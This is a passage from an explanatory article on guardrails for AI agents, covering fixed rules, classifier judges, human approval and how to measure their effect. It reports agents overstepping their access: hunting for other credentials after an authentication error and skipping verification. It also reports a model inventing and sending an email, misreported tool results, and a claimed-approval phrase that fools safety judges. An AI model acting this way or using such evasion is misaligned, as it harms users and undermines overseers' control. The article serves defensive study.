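# Adding guardrails to AI agents: estimating their effect, their side effects and how to roll them back

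## What AI agents do, how they fail and where guardrails sit

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, which are software functions that read files, run commands, query databases or send messages. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and manage calendars. An agent's mistakes can delete data or disclose secrets. A common response is to add a guardrail, which is a check outside the agent's reasoning that can allow, block or alter an input or action, or escalate it to a person, who then decides what to do.

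People can do all the checking themselves. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long worked this way by default, asking the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% by August, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the prompts were probably about routine commands, but a rate that high suggests that many people click without reading. To address this, Anthropic built auto mode, which replaces most of the prompts with an automatic check.

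### One turn of the agent loop

Agents run on a loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the one inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The software around the model joins the user's request to some standing instructions and a list of available tools. The resulting text is the prompt, and the software sends it to the model.
2. The model produces either a final message or a request for a tool call, say a command that lists the files in a folder.
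3. If the model requested a tool call, the software runs it.
4. The software adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model ends the turn by writing a message to the user instead of another request. One turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. The agent's trajectory is the whole sequence of steps it takes on a task.

The model itself only produces text, and other software carries out the command. A developer can therefore put a check between the request and its execution, or at any other place where text passes in or out. Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, lists four such points:

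- the user's input, before the model reads it
- the proposed tool call, before the software runs it
- the tool's result, before it enters the prompt
- the final output, before the user receives it

Foundry offers the two tool checks for agents only, because a plain chatbot has no tool calls to examine. Auto mode also concentrates on tool calls and their results. One component scans tool results for planted instructions and attaches a warning to anything suspicious. Another, a model called a classifier, decides whether to allow or block proposed actions before they run. File reads skip the classifier because they change nothing, and edits inside the project folder skip it because developers can review them through version control.

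Microsoft also describes a more detailed specification with eight points, which adds checks when the agent starts up, when it shuts down, and before and after each query to the model. Where several agents work together, the messages between them need checking too. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) covers those messages and gives the guardrail two options between allowing and blocking. The guardrail can send the agent feedback so that the agent corrects itself, or pause until the user confirms.

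Developers can easily leave a gap between the points where guardrails run. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks run only for the agent that writes the final answer. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* therefore advises developers to put the check next to the tool that changes something. A similar gap can occur in Foundry, where an agent's guardrail completely replaces the one on its underlying model. If a developer gives the agent a violence filter for input and output alone, nothing scans its tool calls for violence.

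### Why checking actions differs from filtering text

A chatbot filter estimates whether text is harmful, and a person usually decides whether to act on that text. An agent may act without a person's involvement, and the harm may come from the effect of a command whose wording looks ordinary. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of a command that deletes every file on a machine. Llama Guard, a family of text classifiers, will rate that command by the words around it, even though the important fact is that the deletion can't be reversed.

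The harm an action does also depends on its destination. An agent can routinely send code to a team's private repository, but sending it to a public one would leak it. Anthropic graded harm in real sessions on a scale where overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live company database scored 7 and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. A text filter has little of the information needed to place an action on such a scale.

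Errors also accumulate over many steps. If each step had an independent 1% chance of going wrong, a run of a hundred steps would contain at least one error 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Real agents do somewhat better than this formula implies. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 580 office tasks with simulated tools. Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, scored 82.3 out of 100 on tasks that needed one round of tool calls and 51.2 on tasks that needed seven rounds, each building on earlier results. If errors had been independent at the one-round rate, it would have scored about 26 on the seven-round tasks. Agents may sometimes recover from a bad step, or the errors may cluster in a few hard tasks. The average task needed only about two rounds, so I would not rely on the exact score at seven, but the decline was steady.

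### Four causes of unwanted actions

Anthropic sorts the dangerous actions of agents by cause, and illustrates them with cases adapted from an internal incident log.

An overeager agent understands what the user wants but goes further to get it than the user would approve of. One agent in the log hit an authentication error partway through a task. Instead of asking for help, it began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens, which could have belonged to a different task. Another agent failed a preliminary check while trying to deploy software, then tried again with an option that skips verification. Such behaviour is tricky to catch because nothing in it is hostile and each action looks like reasonable problem-solving.

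In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what an action will affect. It might think a shared resource is a test copy, or that someone else's work is its own. In one logged case that seems to fit, a user typed "cancel my job" and the agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, even though it could have been a colleague's.

These two causes are hard to tell apart. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of a codebase. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match them and issued a delete command, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic attributes a deletion of remote branches to both overeagerness and a misinterpreted instruction in the same passage.

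The third cause is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page, file or tool result and the agent follows them instead of the user's. The software developer Simon Willison worries about this more than about accidental damage. Some models are much more susceptible than others. Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios, ten times each, in July 2026. Anthropic reports that, with approval checks off, 19% of the attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an average of 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's own latest models. The testers built their own browser connection, so these figures exclude any protection from each company's own browser tools.

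Finally, a misaligned model might pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not currently see this in practice. Its system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a search through several hundred thousand transcripts from training, which found overeager behaviour and misreported tool results but no sign of unexpected coherent goals. This offers limited reassurance, because another AI model reviewed the transcripts and the result covers one company's model at one date.

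Anthropic argues that all four cases call for the same defence, blocking the action. That seems right for the moment of blocking, but it is less true for predicting how much a guardrail will help. An attacker can study the check and rewrite the attack, whereas a user's vague request does not change in response to the check.

The four causes also leave out many ordinary failures in which the agent skips a step. Naik and colleagues found that missing tool calls made up more than half the failures of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro. An agent that creates a calendar event without first checking for conflicts does nothing that resembles an attack or a deletion. A check on actions can detect the omission only when the agent makes its next call.

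### Counting a guardrail's mistakes

A guardrail that allows some actions and blocks others can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless action that it blocks, and a false negative is an unwanted action that it allows. The false positive rate is the share of *harmless* actions that it blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of *unwanted* actions that it allows, so the two rates have different denominators. The base rate is the share of all checked actions that are unwanted.

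Anthropic's tests of auto mode supply realistic numbers. The complete check had a false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and a false negative rate of 17% on 52 real overeager actions. Suppose that a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls and that one call in a thousand is unwanted (that base rate is an assumption, chosen for easy arithmetic). Then the guardrail would sort the calls roughly like this:

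| | Guardrail blocks it | Guardrail lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted action | 83 (correct block) | 17 (false negative) | 100 |
| Harmless action | 400 (false positive) | 99,500 (correct pass) | 99,900 |

Of the 483 blocked actions, 400 are harmless. The guardrail wrongly blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions, but there are far more of them than unwanted ones. If one call in a hundred were unwanted, the same guardrail with the same error rates would block about 830 unwanted actions and 396 harmless ones, so most of its blocks would be correct. The two error rates alone are therefore not enough to tell whether a blocked action was probably unwanted.

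### Training, prompts and permissions

Developers have other ways to change what an agent does, and people sometimes call all of them guardrails. Distinguishing them is useful because they fail differently.

Training changes the model so that it proposes fewer unwanted actions, while a guardrail leaves the model unchanged. *AgentTrust* describes the two as complementary, because an external check needs no retraining and can catch mistakes that a trained model still makes.

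An instruction in the prompt ("do not delete anything without asking") also leaves the model unchanged, but it works only if the model follows it. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on computer tasks that the testers had secretly made impossible. The model often worked around the obstacle in ways the user had not asked for, even when its instructions discouraged this. For example, when asked to forward an email that did not exist, the model sometimes wrote one from invented information and sent it.

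Instructions can still help. In a separate set of coding tests in the same report, additional prompting noticeably improved the model's safety scores. Naik and colleagues found that safety instructions raised the overall score of DeepSeek-V3.2 by 5.5 points, changed that of Claude Opus 4.5 by only 0.4 and slightly lowered that of GPT-5.2 Pro. Guardrails on tool calls worked better than the instructions for all six models in that study. An instruction can make a model less likely to propose an unwanted action, but it can't block the action if the model proposes it anyway.

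Limits on permissions remove an ability from an agent. An agent without the password to a live database cannot delete its rows, even if it has misread something, and no classifier has to recognise the deletion as dangerous. A sandbox, a closed-off environment for running commands, also removes abilities, but only for what runs inside it. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the built-in tool for running commands, and that tools from outside providers have to enforce their own guardrails.

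### Three questions before adding a guardrail

Somebody who has just watched an agent delete the wrong branches will want to add a check at once. Three questions should come first.

How much a guardrail helps depends on how often unwanted actions occur and what share of them it detects. A guardrail that detects the last incident may still miss most future ones.

When a guardrail blocks an action, the agent keeps running and may retry, give up or look for another way to complete its task. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that blocking individual unsafe actions does not by itself ensure that the agent completes its task safely.

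Switching off a guardrail can restore broad permissions that it had suspended, as happens with Claude Code's auto mode. Many users had written rules that let the agent run almost any command without asking. Auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules because they would let commands skip the classifier entirely. It does not delete them, so they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

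## How guardrails decide what to block, and what each kind can guarantee

The broad permissions that auto mode sets aside are fixed rules. Most guardrails in use combine fixed rules, classifiers and requests for human approval. A fixed rule can make a specific action impossible, whereas a classifier can only make it less likely. Human approval guarantees that somebody has the chance to look at the action, but not that they judge it well.

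### Fixed rules

A fixed rule is ordinary code that runs after the agent requests a tool call and before the software executes it. The code compares the tool's name, its arguments and some stored facts with conditions that a developer wrote in advance, and the same inputs always produce the same decision. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, call these checks symbolic guardrails. One of their examples is an airline's customer service agent, which can look up bookings and cancel tickets but can't browse the internet or run arbitrary code. A policy for its cancellation tool, based on the rules they describe, could look like this:

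For every call to `cancel_ticket(user_id, ticket_id)`:

1. Block the call if `authenticate_user` has not yet succeeded in this session.
2. Block it if `user_id` does not match the owner on the ticket.
3. Block it if the customer has already flown any part of the booking.
4. Show the customer a fixed confirmation message, and block the call unless they answer yes.

Suppose a customer talks the agent into cancelling a trip whose first leg they have already flown. The agent requests the cancellation call, the code looks up the booking, and condition 3 blocks the call. How the customer persuaded the agent doesn't affect the result, because the check doesn't take the conversation as input.

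Rules like these can express facts about identity, order and status. With a little memory they can also limit amounts, for example by keeping a running total of refunds per customer. But they can't fully express the airline policy in the study, which also forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, because somebody has to interpret what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest a cruder rule that blocks the compensation tool until the customer uses the word "compensation". That rule would keep the tool blocked for a customer who writes "you owe me for the hotel" and unlock it for one who writes "I don't want compensation". Rules on tool calls also wouldn't apply if the agent falsely told a customer that a refund was on its way.

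The guarantee also covers only the tools that run the check. An airline agent has one way to cancel a ticket, but a coding agent that can run shell commands can delete a file with a delete command, a Python script or a build tool, so a developer has to anticipate every route. Anthropic's auto mode has a similar problem because it relies on a list of broad permissions to set aside, and the company acknowledges that any such list will be incomplete.

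In *What Can Be Enforced?*, a preprint under review, Ray (2026) works out which policies a fixed rule can enforce perfectly, meaning that it stops every violation without blocking any compliant behaviour. Ray assumes that the rule has correct information about any fact it needs, such as who owns a ticket, and that nobody can undo an action once it has run. Under these assumptions, perfect enforcement is possible if and only if each violation happens at a definite step and the rule can identify that step from the actions so far.

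A cap of $500 per recipient per day meets both conditions. The software keeps a running total *s* for each recipient and day, and allows a new transfer of *v* dollars only if *s* + *v* ≤ 500. A policy that requires a confirmation at some point after every payment doesn't meet them, because the software must decide on the payment before the confirmation exists. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may block one that somebody would have confirmed. The airline policy above avoids this problem by asking for confirmation first.

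Developers can also write rules that don't do what they intended, and a more expressive rule language makes such mistakes harder to find. Ray proves that no program can determine in every case whether a set of rules will ever block anything if the rule language has two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. A program can determine this for simple caps and quotas, whose counters only go up.

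### How much rules can cover

Developers can't write a rule for a requirement that nobody has stated. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks that test the safety or security of agents and found that 85% had no concrete policy. Forty-nine gave the agent no safety instructions, and 19 gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", but didn't define what that meant.

Another version of the study, *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents*, describes two tasks in a benchmark for sales software that no single rule fits because of this vagueness. In one, the agent must refuse to say whether a potential customer counts as qualified "considering the recent discussions", because answering would violate privacy. In the other, it must answer almost the same question, which begins "after assessing recent discussions" instead.

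Only five of the 80 benchmarks had concrete rules for the agent as a whole, and all five tested agents with a narrow job. The researchers analysed the policies from two of these benchmarks, one for the airline agent and one for an in-car voice assistant, and used language models to generate a third for an agent that handles medical records. The three policies contained 126 requirements on the agent, and the researchers judged that rules could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. Nearly all of the 93 needed only simple checks like those in the cancellation policy.

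I would be careful about applying the 74% elsewhere, because the share was 86% for the two policies written by people (59 of 69) and 60% for the generated one (34 of 57). The researchers also left out ten of the 34 because, besides programming, they required medical knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

They then ran agents on all three benchmarks with the full policy in the prompt, with and without rules to enforce it:

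| Agent and model | Tasks with a violation, without rules | Tasks completed, without rules | Tasks completed, with rules | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% | 0.18 |
| Airline service, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% | 1.00 |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% | <0.01 |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% | <0.01 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the rules had no effect. The study counted only violations of requirements that the rules enforced, so adding the rules necessarily reduced violations to zero in every row.

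The results on task success are more informative. Completion rose in every row, although people often expect guardrails to interfere with tasks. Some of the gains are weak evidence. GPT-5's gain on the airline test was a single task out of 50. The medical agent's gain depends on the comparison. When it could send generic web requests instead of using a set of specific tools, it completed 64% of tasks without rules, which was not significantly different from 67%.

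Some tools needed an extra argument for the rules to work, such as the customer's ID for a cancellation, and having to supply it may also have made the agent more careful. That can't explain the in-car result, which showed the largest gain, because no tool there changed its arguments. The researchers suggest that the error message from a blocked call helped the agent find an acceptable alternative. The study gives decent evidence that well-specified rules needn't reduce task success for narrow agents, but it didn't test general-purpose ones.

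### Classifiers and auto mode

Developers use a classifier for requirements they can't write as conditions in code. It takes a text description of the proposed action and outputs a verdict or a risk score. If it outputs a score, the developer picks a threshold, and the guardrail blocks every action that scores at or above it. A lower threshold blocks more unwanted actions but also more harmless ones. People often call the classifier a judge when it is a general language model instructed to assess the action.

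Auto mode uses a judge, but many actions never reach it. A proposed action goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies any rules the user has set to deny an action or to ask first. Anthropic's documentation puts these before the classifier.
2. It allows tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, along with narrow permissions that the user has granted, such as running a code formatter.
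3. It allows edits to files inside the project folder.
4. It sends everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. A fast filter answers yes or no in a single token (the smallest unit of text a model produces), with instructions to lean towards blocking. If the filter doesn't flag the action, the action runs.
5. If the filter flags the action, the same model considers the same input again, reasons step by step and makes the final decision.

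*Shall We Approve?* (2026), which compares its own approval system with auto mode, also describes auto mode as having built-in rules and a two-stage classifier.

Using two stages saves money because the slow reasoning runs only on actions that the filter flags. Auto mode blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so the second stage can remove false positives (reducing the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4% in Anthropic's tests) but can't catch an unwanted action that the filter missed. It will also sometimes release an unwanted action that the filter caught.

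The classifier's prompt has a fixed part and three parts that users can edit. The fixed part tells the classifier to judge what an action would really do, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should assess the script's contents. The editable parts list the systems to trust, the kinds of action to block and the exceptions. The default has more than twenty block rules, which cover actions such as sending internal data outside, switching off logging and pushing code straight to a project's main branch. Anything the agent decides on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a user who asks "can we fix this?" hasn't authorised a change.

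The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes two other things that might seem useful.

The classifier is not shown the agent's own prose because it could lead the classifier to a bad decision. An agent trying to delete something might write that the user implicitly approved the deletion earlier, and a classifier that read this might treat the claim as true.

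The classifier isn't shown tool results because hostile instructions usually enter through them. Suppose the agent reads a file containing an instruction to post the project's passwords to a web address, and then tries to do so. Without seeing the file, the classifier can still detect that the user never asked for this. But if the agent cancels a job using a number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine without tool results whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

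Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs for the classifier. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made it worse at detecting overeager actions. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had the user's messages and correctly identified the danger, but accepted weak evidence that the user had permitted the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the prompt, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

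When an agent delegates part of a task to a second agent, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so everything the second agent does can look authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction when the first agent delegates. It checks again when the results come back, but this second check only attaches a warning.

### What a classifier can guarantee

A classifier will make mistakes, but a developer might still hope to put a limit on them. Ray shows how to do this under some demanding assumptions. Let *H* be the largest number of actions an agent proposes in one episode, meaning one run of a task, and let δ be the share of episodes in which the developer is willing to let a violation through. The developer collects examples of violating actions, scores them with the classifier and sets the threshold so that the chance of allowing a violation is at most δ/*H*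 per action. Then

E[unsafe episode] ≤ δ.

The expected share of episodes in which a violation gets through is no more than the target, δ. If the classifier allows each violation with probability *r*, the probability that at least one gets through in an episode of *H* actions is at most *H* × *r*, which equals δ when *r* is δ/*H*. For episodes of 20 actions and a target of 10%, the classifier can miss at most 0.5% of violations.

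The guarantee mainly assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the violations in real use together with the collected ones would make no statistical difference. It also holds only on average, over many episodes and many possible sets of examples, so any one threshold may still not be good enough.

The guardrail can also meet the target by blocking everything, which happens whenever there are too few violating examples. With *n* such examples, the procedure can set any other threshold only if (*n* + 1) × δ/*H* is at least 1. The target of 10% over 20 actions would take 199 examples. By the same formula, the 52 real overeager actions that Anthropic collected would be too few for a target below about 38% for episodes of that length. The formula is pessimistic, because the theory allows for every action being a violation. Still, in one of Ray's tests, all 23 judges ended up blocking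 everything at a 5% target for single actions.

Attackers weaken the guarantee further. If an attacker can raise the chance of a miss by up to η per action by changing the text the judge reads, the limit becomes δ + *H*η. Over 20 actions, an η of 5 percentage points adds 100 points to the limit, which makes it useless. In Ray's tests, a short phrase claiming that an administrator had already approved the action raised the miss rates of 8 of 11 judges by 20 to 60 points. The miss rate of Google's Gemma-2-9B rose from 23% to 80%. Two Claude models missed fewer violations with the phrase than without it, though the sample was too small to tell whether the difference was real.

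Ray also tested Llama-Guard-3-8B, a deployed safety classifier from Meta. On a set of 60 labelled tool calls, it flagged 85% of the violations and wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless calls. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, it flagged only 54% of the attackers' goals at a similar false positive rate of 10%.

Ray's explanation is that Llama Guard looks for harmful content, and many actions that an agent shouldn't take contain none. That is probably part of the reason, but other judges also did worse on AgentDojo. This version of the test presented 97 ordinary user requests and 35 attacker goals as bare sentences, without the surrounding conversation or a tool call. A request to send an email can look the same whether it comes from a user or an attacker, so 54% may not reflect how well Llama Guard would do inside a real agent. Still, the drop shows that a classifier's results on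 one kind of violation don't reliably predict its results on another.

### Human approval

With human approval, the software pauses before a tool call, shows a person the proposed action and waits for their decision. Claude Code does this in what is now called manual mode.

It matters whether code or the agent triggers the pause. The in-car benchmark instructs the agent to list the details of certain actions and get an explicit yes from the driver, but an agent that overlooks this instruction won't ask. Hong and colleagues therefore put the confirmation in code, as in condition 4 of the airline policy.

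A person's main advantage over a classifier is that they may already know what it has to infer. A user who asks an agent to delete old branches, for example, knows which ones they mean. But this helps only when the person approving is the one whose interests need protecting. An airline customer will approve a refund they aren't entitled to, so their confirmation protects them, but not the airline, from the agent's mistakes.

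People also stop reading the prompts, as the 93% and 97% approval rates suggest. Ray's proofs treat a human reviewer as equivalent to a perfect rule only if the reviewer never lets a violation through, and they don't cover reviewers who sometimes do. Anthropic similarly describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off every check, but arguably a step backwards for those who read each prompt carefully.

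Sometimes nobody is available to approve an agent's actions, for example when it runs from a script overnight. In current versions of Claude Code, such runs start in manual mode unless the developer chooses another. Anthropic's documentation says that the software then denies any call that needs approval, unless the developer has arranged for it to be approved.

### What happens after a flag

When a check flags an action, the developer has several options for what comes next:

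| Response | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The software ends the run | A single false positive ends the task |
| Deny and continue | The action doesn't run, and the agent carries on | The agent may look for another route to the same result |
| Return feedback | The agent also receives the reason for the block | The reason may help a hostile agent find a gap |
| Ask a person | The run pauses until somebody decides | The person may be away or may not read closely |
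| Hand over to a weaker model | A less capable but more trusted model takes the step | It may do the task badly |

Auto mode combines several of these. It denies the action, gives the agent the reason, and tells it to find a safer path instead of working around the block. The test system in *Shall We Approve?* also gives the agent the reason, but it rolls back the blocked command, which works only if commands are reversible.

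Auto mode stops the agent and asks the user after 3 consecutive denials or 20 in total, or ends the process if there is no user to ask. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, three independent false positives in a row would occur about once in 16 million sets of three harmless actions. Three denials in a row therefore suggest that the agent keeps trying to do something blocked or that the classifier keeps misreading the same situation. Twenty false positives would accumulate after about 5,000 harmless checked actions, so a very long session could reach the total limit through false positives alone.

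Handing control to a weaker model makes the most sense when the developer distrusts the main model. Auto mode instead returns control to the same agent or to the user. Ray analyses the more general case in which a guardrail replaces a blocked action with a safe one. Replacement can save some of the work that a plain block would lose, but it can't enforce any policy that blocking couldn't.

The check can also fail. If the check on Anthropic's server times out without returning a verdict, Claude Code denies the action, which engineers call failing closed. A guardrail that fails open lets actions through when its check fails.

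### Should developers rely on rules alone?

The case for relying only on deterministic checks is that even a low error rate doesn't guarantee that a forbidden action will never happen. Hong and colleagues argue that a cautious company needs to know whether it can rule an action out, not just how the agent usually behaves. A single leak of patient records could outweigh thousands of successful tasks. Better models help, but in the airline test, a fifth of the tasks still had violations after the move from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

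Repeated attempts make this worse. If a classifier misses 5% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 14 times has a 51% chance of getting through at least once. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better. The phrase about an administrator's approval fooled most of the judges in Ray's test, but it wouldn't affect a $500 transfer cap, because the cap depends only on the amount, the recipient and the date.

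Many requirements depend on what somebody intended, which fixed rules can't detect. Ray tested a related problem by taking 123 tool calls from AgentDojo and making two versions of each, with identical actions and text. The instruction came from the user in one version and from an untrusted tool result in the other. A check that looks only at the call can do no better than chance at telling them apart. A judge model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) rated the unauthorised version as riskier in 94% of the pairs, while one with 3 billion mostly gave both versions the same score.

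A rule could also use the source of an instruction if the software reliably tracked where each piece of text came from, and some researchers build systems that do this. It is harder to write a rule when the instruction came from the user but its meaning is unclear. The software can't determine from the source alone whether a user who wrote "clean up old branches" meant to include those on the shared server. A developer could forbid the agent to delete any shared branch, which would guarantee that none are deleted but also block the deletions users wanted. Or the rule could require confirmation each time, so that a person decides whether the deletion was intended.

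In practice the two sides are closer than this suggests. Hong and colleagues recommend rules wherever possible and model judges for the critical requirements that remain, and Ray recommends much the same. Auto mode also combines rules with a classifier. A user's deny rules apply in every mode, and by default the classifier doesn't receive commands that Claude Code recognises as deleting a critical folder, such as the user's home directory. Anthropic says in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

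Hong and colleagues still disagree with Anthropic about agents with open-ended tasks, for which nobody can list the requirements in advance. They think such agents remain too risky for businesses where one incident could be severe. Anthropic argues that an imperfect classifier can still be worth having for developers who would otherwise run the agent with no checks. I think both are right about the cases they have in mind. An airline can give its agent a handful of tools and write rules for each, but a programmer who wants an agent to run arbitrary commands can't do that without making the agent much less useful.

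## What it means for a guardrail to be effective

Anthropic's case for an imperfect classifier rests on the claim that it improves on having no check at all. Testing this claim requires deciding what counts as an improvement, and people who call a guardrail effective may mean any of four quantities:

- the share of unwanted actions that it flags
- the share of trajectories with an unwanted action in which it prevents that action
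- the change in harm compared with running the same agent unguarded
- the change in how many tasks the agent completes

An invented example shows how much these can differ. An agent runs 1,000 tasks of 20 tool calls each, and in 50 of the tasks one call deletes files that somebody still needs. A guardrail flags 90% of these deletions and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless calls.

The guardrail flags 45 of the 50 deletions. In 15 of those cases the agent then deletes the files with another command, which the guardrail doesn't detect, so the files survive in only 30 of the 50 tasks. Forty of the deletions would take an hour each to repair, and the other ten would take 100 hours each. If the guardrail prevents 28 of the one-hour deletions and 2 of the 100-hour ones, it saves 228 of the 1,040 hours of repair work.

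Most of the false positives occur in the other 950 tasks. The chance that the guardrail blocks at least one of 20 harmless calls is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, so it interrupts about 173 of these tasks. If the agent would otherwise have completed all 950 but gives up on a third of the interrupted tasks, it now fails about 58.

| Quantity | Result in the example |
|---|---|
| Unwanted actions flagged | 45 of 50 (90%) |
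| Trajectories in which the files survive | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Change in harm | 22% fewer hours of repair |
| Change in tasks completed | 58 fewer of the 950 harmless tasks |

A vendor could truthfully advertise this guardrail as 90% effective.

### Good detection with little effect

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) began by measuring how well guardrails judge single actions on a desktop computer. People labelled 324 proposed actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The best guardrail, a prompted Gemini 3 Pro Preview (a Google model since superseded), agreed with their labels 79.9% of the time.

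The researchers then put this guardrail in front of an agent for 45 full tasks, each with a safe route and a tempting unsafe shortcut. In one, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, and the browser also holds entries from other sites that the agent should leave alone. Without the guardrail, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With it, the agent completed 28 safely and 15 unsafely, and the software ended the other two runs after repeated blocks. The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one, halted another unsafe run, and halted one that would have been safe.

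This is largely because 79.9% is an average over easy and hard cases. The guardrail judged all 49 actions from ordinary tasks correctly, but only half of the 58 from tasks with added hazards, and all the full tasks had added hazards. A difference of two unsafe runs in 45 could be due to chance, though a large benefit would probably have shown up.

A guardrail's results depend on which actions it has to judge, as they did for Llama Guard in Ray's tests. DeAction, a guardrail built for computer-use agents, had a reported accuracy of 84% on its makers' benchmark but 58% on the OSGuard actions, where it caught only 21% of the unsafe ones.

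### Measuring whole trajectories

Over a whole run, the timing of an intervention matters as well. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, define several measures that take the trajectory as the unit. Their guardrail is a small model that keeps a running summary of the trajectory and estimates the risk of each action before it executes. Let *h* be the first hazard step, meaning the first action that would cause concrete harm if it ran, and let *g* be the step at which the guardrail first intervenes. Then:

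- Safety Rate = unsafe trajectories with any intervention ÷ all unsafe trajectories
- False positive rate = safe trajectories with any intervention ÷ all safe trajectories
- Pre-Hazard Intervention Recall = unsafe trajectories with *g* < *h* ÷ unsafe trajectories with a known *h*
- Mean Advance Steps = the average of *h* − *g* over trajectories with *g* < *h*

This false positive rate is measured per trajectory, so it isn't comparable with a per-action rate. Auto mode's 0.4% per action would become about 8% per trajectory if each trajectory had 20 independent checks.

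Safety Rate counts interventions as successes even when they come after the damage. Pre-Hazard Intervention Recall leaves out interventions at the hazard step itself, although a check that runs before execution is still in time at that step. The share of trajectories in which the guardrail acts in time (*g* ≤ *h*) lies between the two metrics, which can be far apart. On the ASSE-Security benchmark, the guardrail PolicyGuard had a Safety Rate of 85.1% and a Pre-Hazard Intervention Recall of 6.0%.

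Choosing the hazard step also takes judgement. On the three benchmarks without ready-made step labels, two human reviewers chose exactly the same step in 80% to 88% of cases. At least one of the reported Mean Advance Steps values also doesn't follow the printed definition. Under that definition, every qualifying trajectory has an advance of at least one step, so the average can't be below 1, but DreamGuard's value on ASSE-Security is 0.61.

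A guardrail can raise its Safety Rate by intervening more. When Lin and colleagues removed their model's memory of the trajectory, its Safety Rate on ASSE-Security rose from 77% to 100%, but its false positive rate rose from 10% to 74%.

Intervening earlier isn't always better either. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026), a study of guardrails for agents that operate phones, separates the violation from the period in which blocking is justified. In its example, the user authorises a payment to a number that the agent reads in a chat at step 2. The agent selects a different recipient at step 6 and confirms the transfer at step 9. Only the confirmation is unsafe, but a guardrail may block from step 6 onwards, because the agent's actions no longer follow from the user's request. Zhang and colleagues would count a block at step 4 as premature, whereas it would count as a success under Pre-Hazard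 Intervention Recall. The small model they started from intervened prematurely for 58.6% of violations, and training reduced this to 5.2%.

All of these rates describe how the guardrail behaves. To measure its effect, one also needs the result without it. Lin and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 on 48 unsafe and 52 benign cases, and a language model judged the outcomes:

| Guardrail | Safe outcomes in 48 unsafe cases | Benign tasks completed, of 52 |
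|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 49 |
| SafePred | 20 | 35 |
| DreamGuard | 35 | 47 |

DreamGuard's safety rate in this test is 73%, but nine of the 35 safe outcomes would probably have happened without it, so it probably raised the rate by about 54 percentage points. With SafePred, a competing guardrail, the agent had 11 more safe outcomes but completed 14 fewer benign tasks.

### Recovery, disruption and the break-even point

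The change in completed tasks has two parts, because an intervention can rescue a run that was going to fail or spoil one that was going to succeed. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, separate the two by running the same tasks with and without an intervention. In their experiments a critic, which is a second model that predicts whether the agent will fail, interrupts the agent when failure looks likely. One pass of the model Qwen-3-8B through 100 questions came out like this:

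| | Fails with critic | Succeeds with critic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails without critic | 35 | 7 (recovered) | 42 |
| Succeeds without critic | 11 (disrupted) | 47 | 58 |

Three rates summarise the table. The failure rate *p* is the share of tasks that fail without the critic, here 42%. The recovery rate *r* is the share of those failed tasks that succeed with the critic, 7/42 or about 17%. The disruption rate *d* is the share of originally successful tasks that fail with the critic, 11/58 or about 19%.

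Recoveries make up *p·r* of all tasks and disruptions make up (1 − *p*)·*d*, so

change in success rate = *p·r* − (1 − *p*)·*d*.

For the table this gives 7% − 11% = −4 points. The change is positive when *p·r* > (1 − *p*)·*d*. Adding *p·d* to both sides gives *p*(*r* + *d*) > *d*, and therefore

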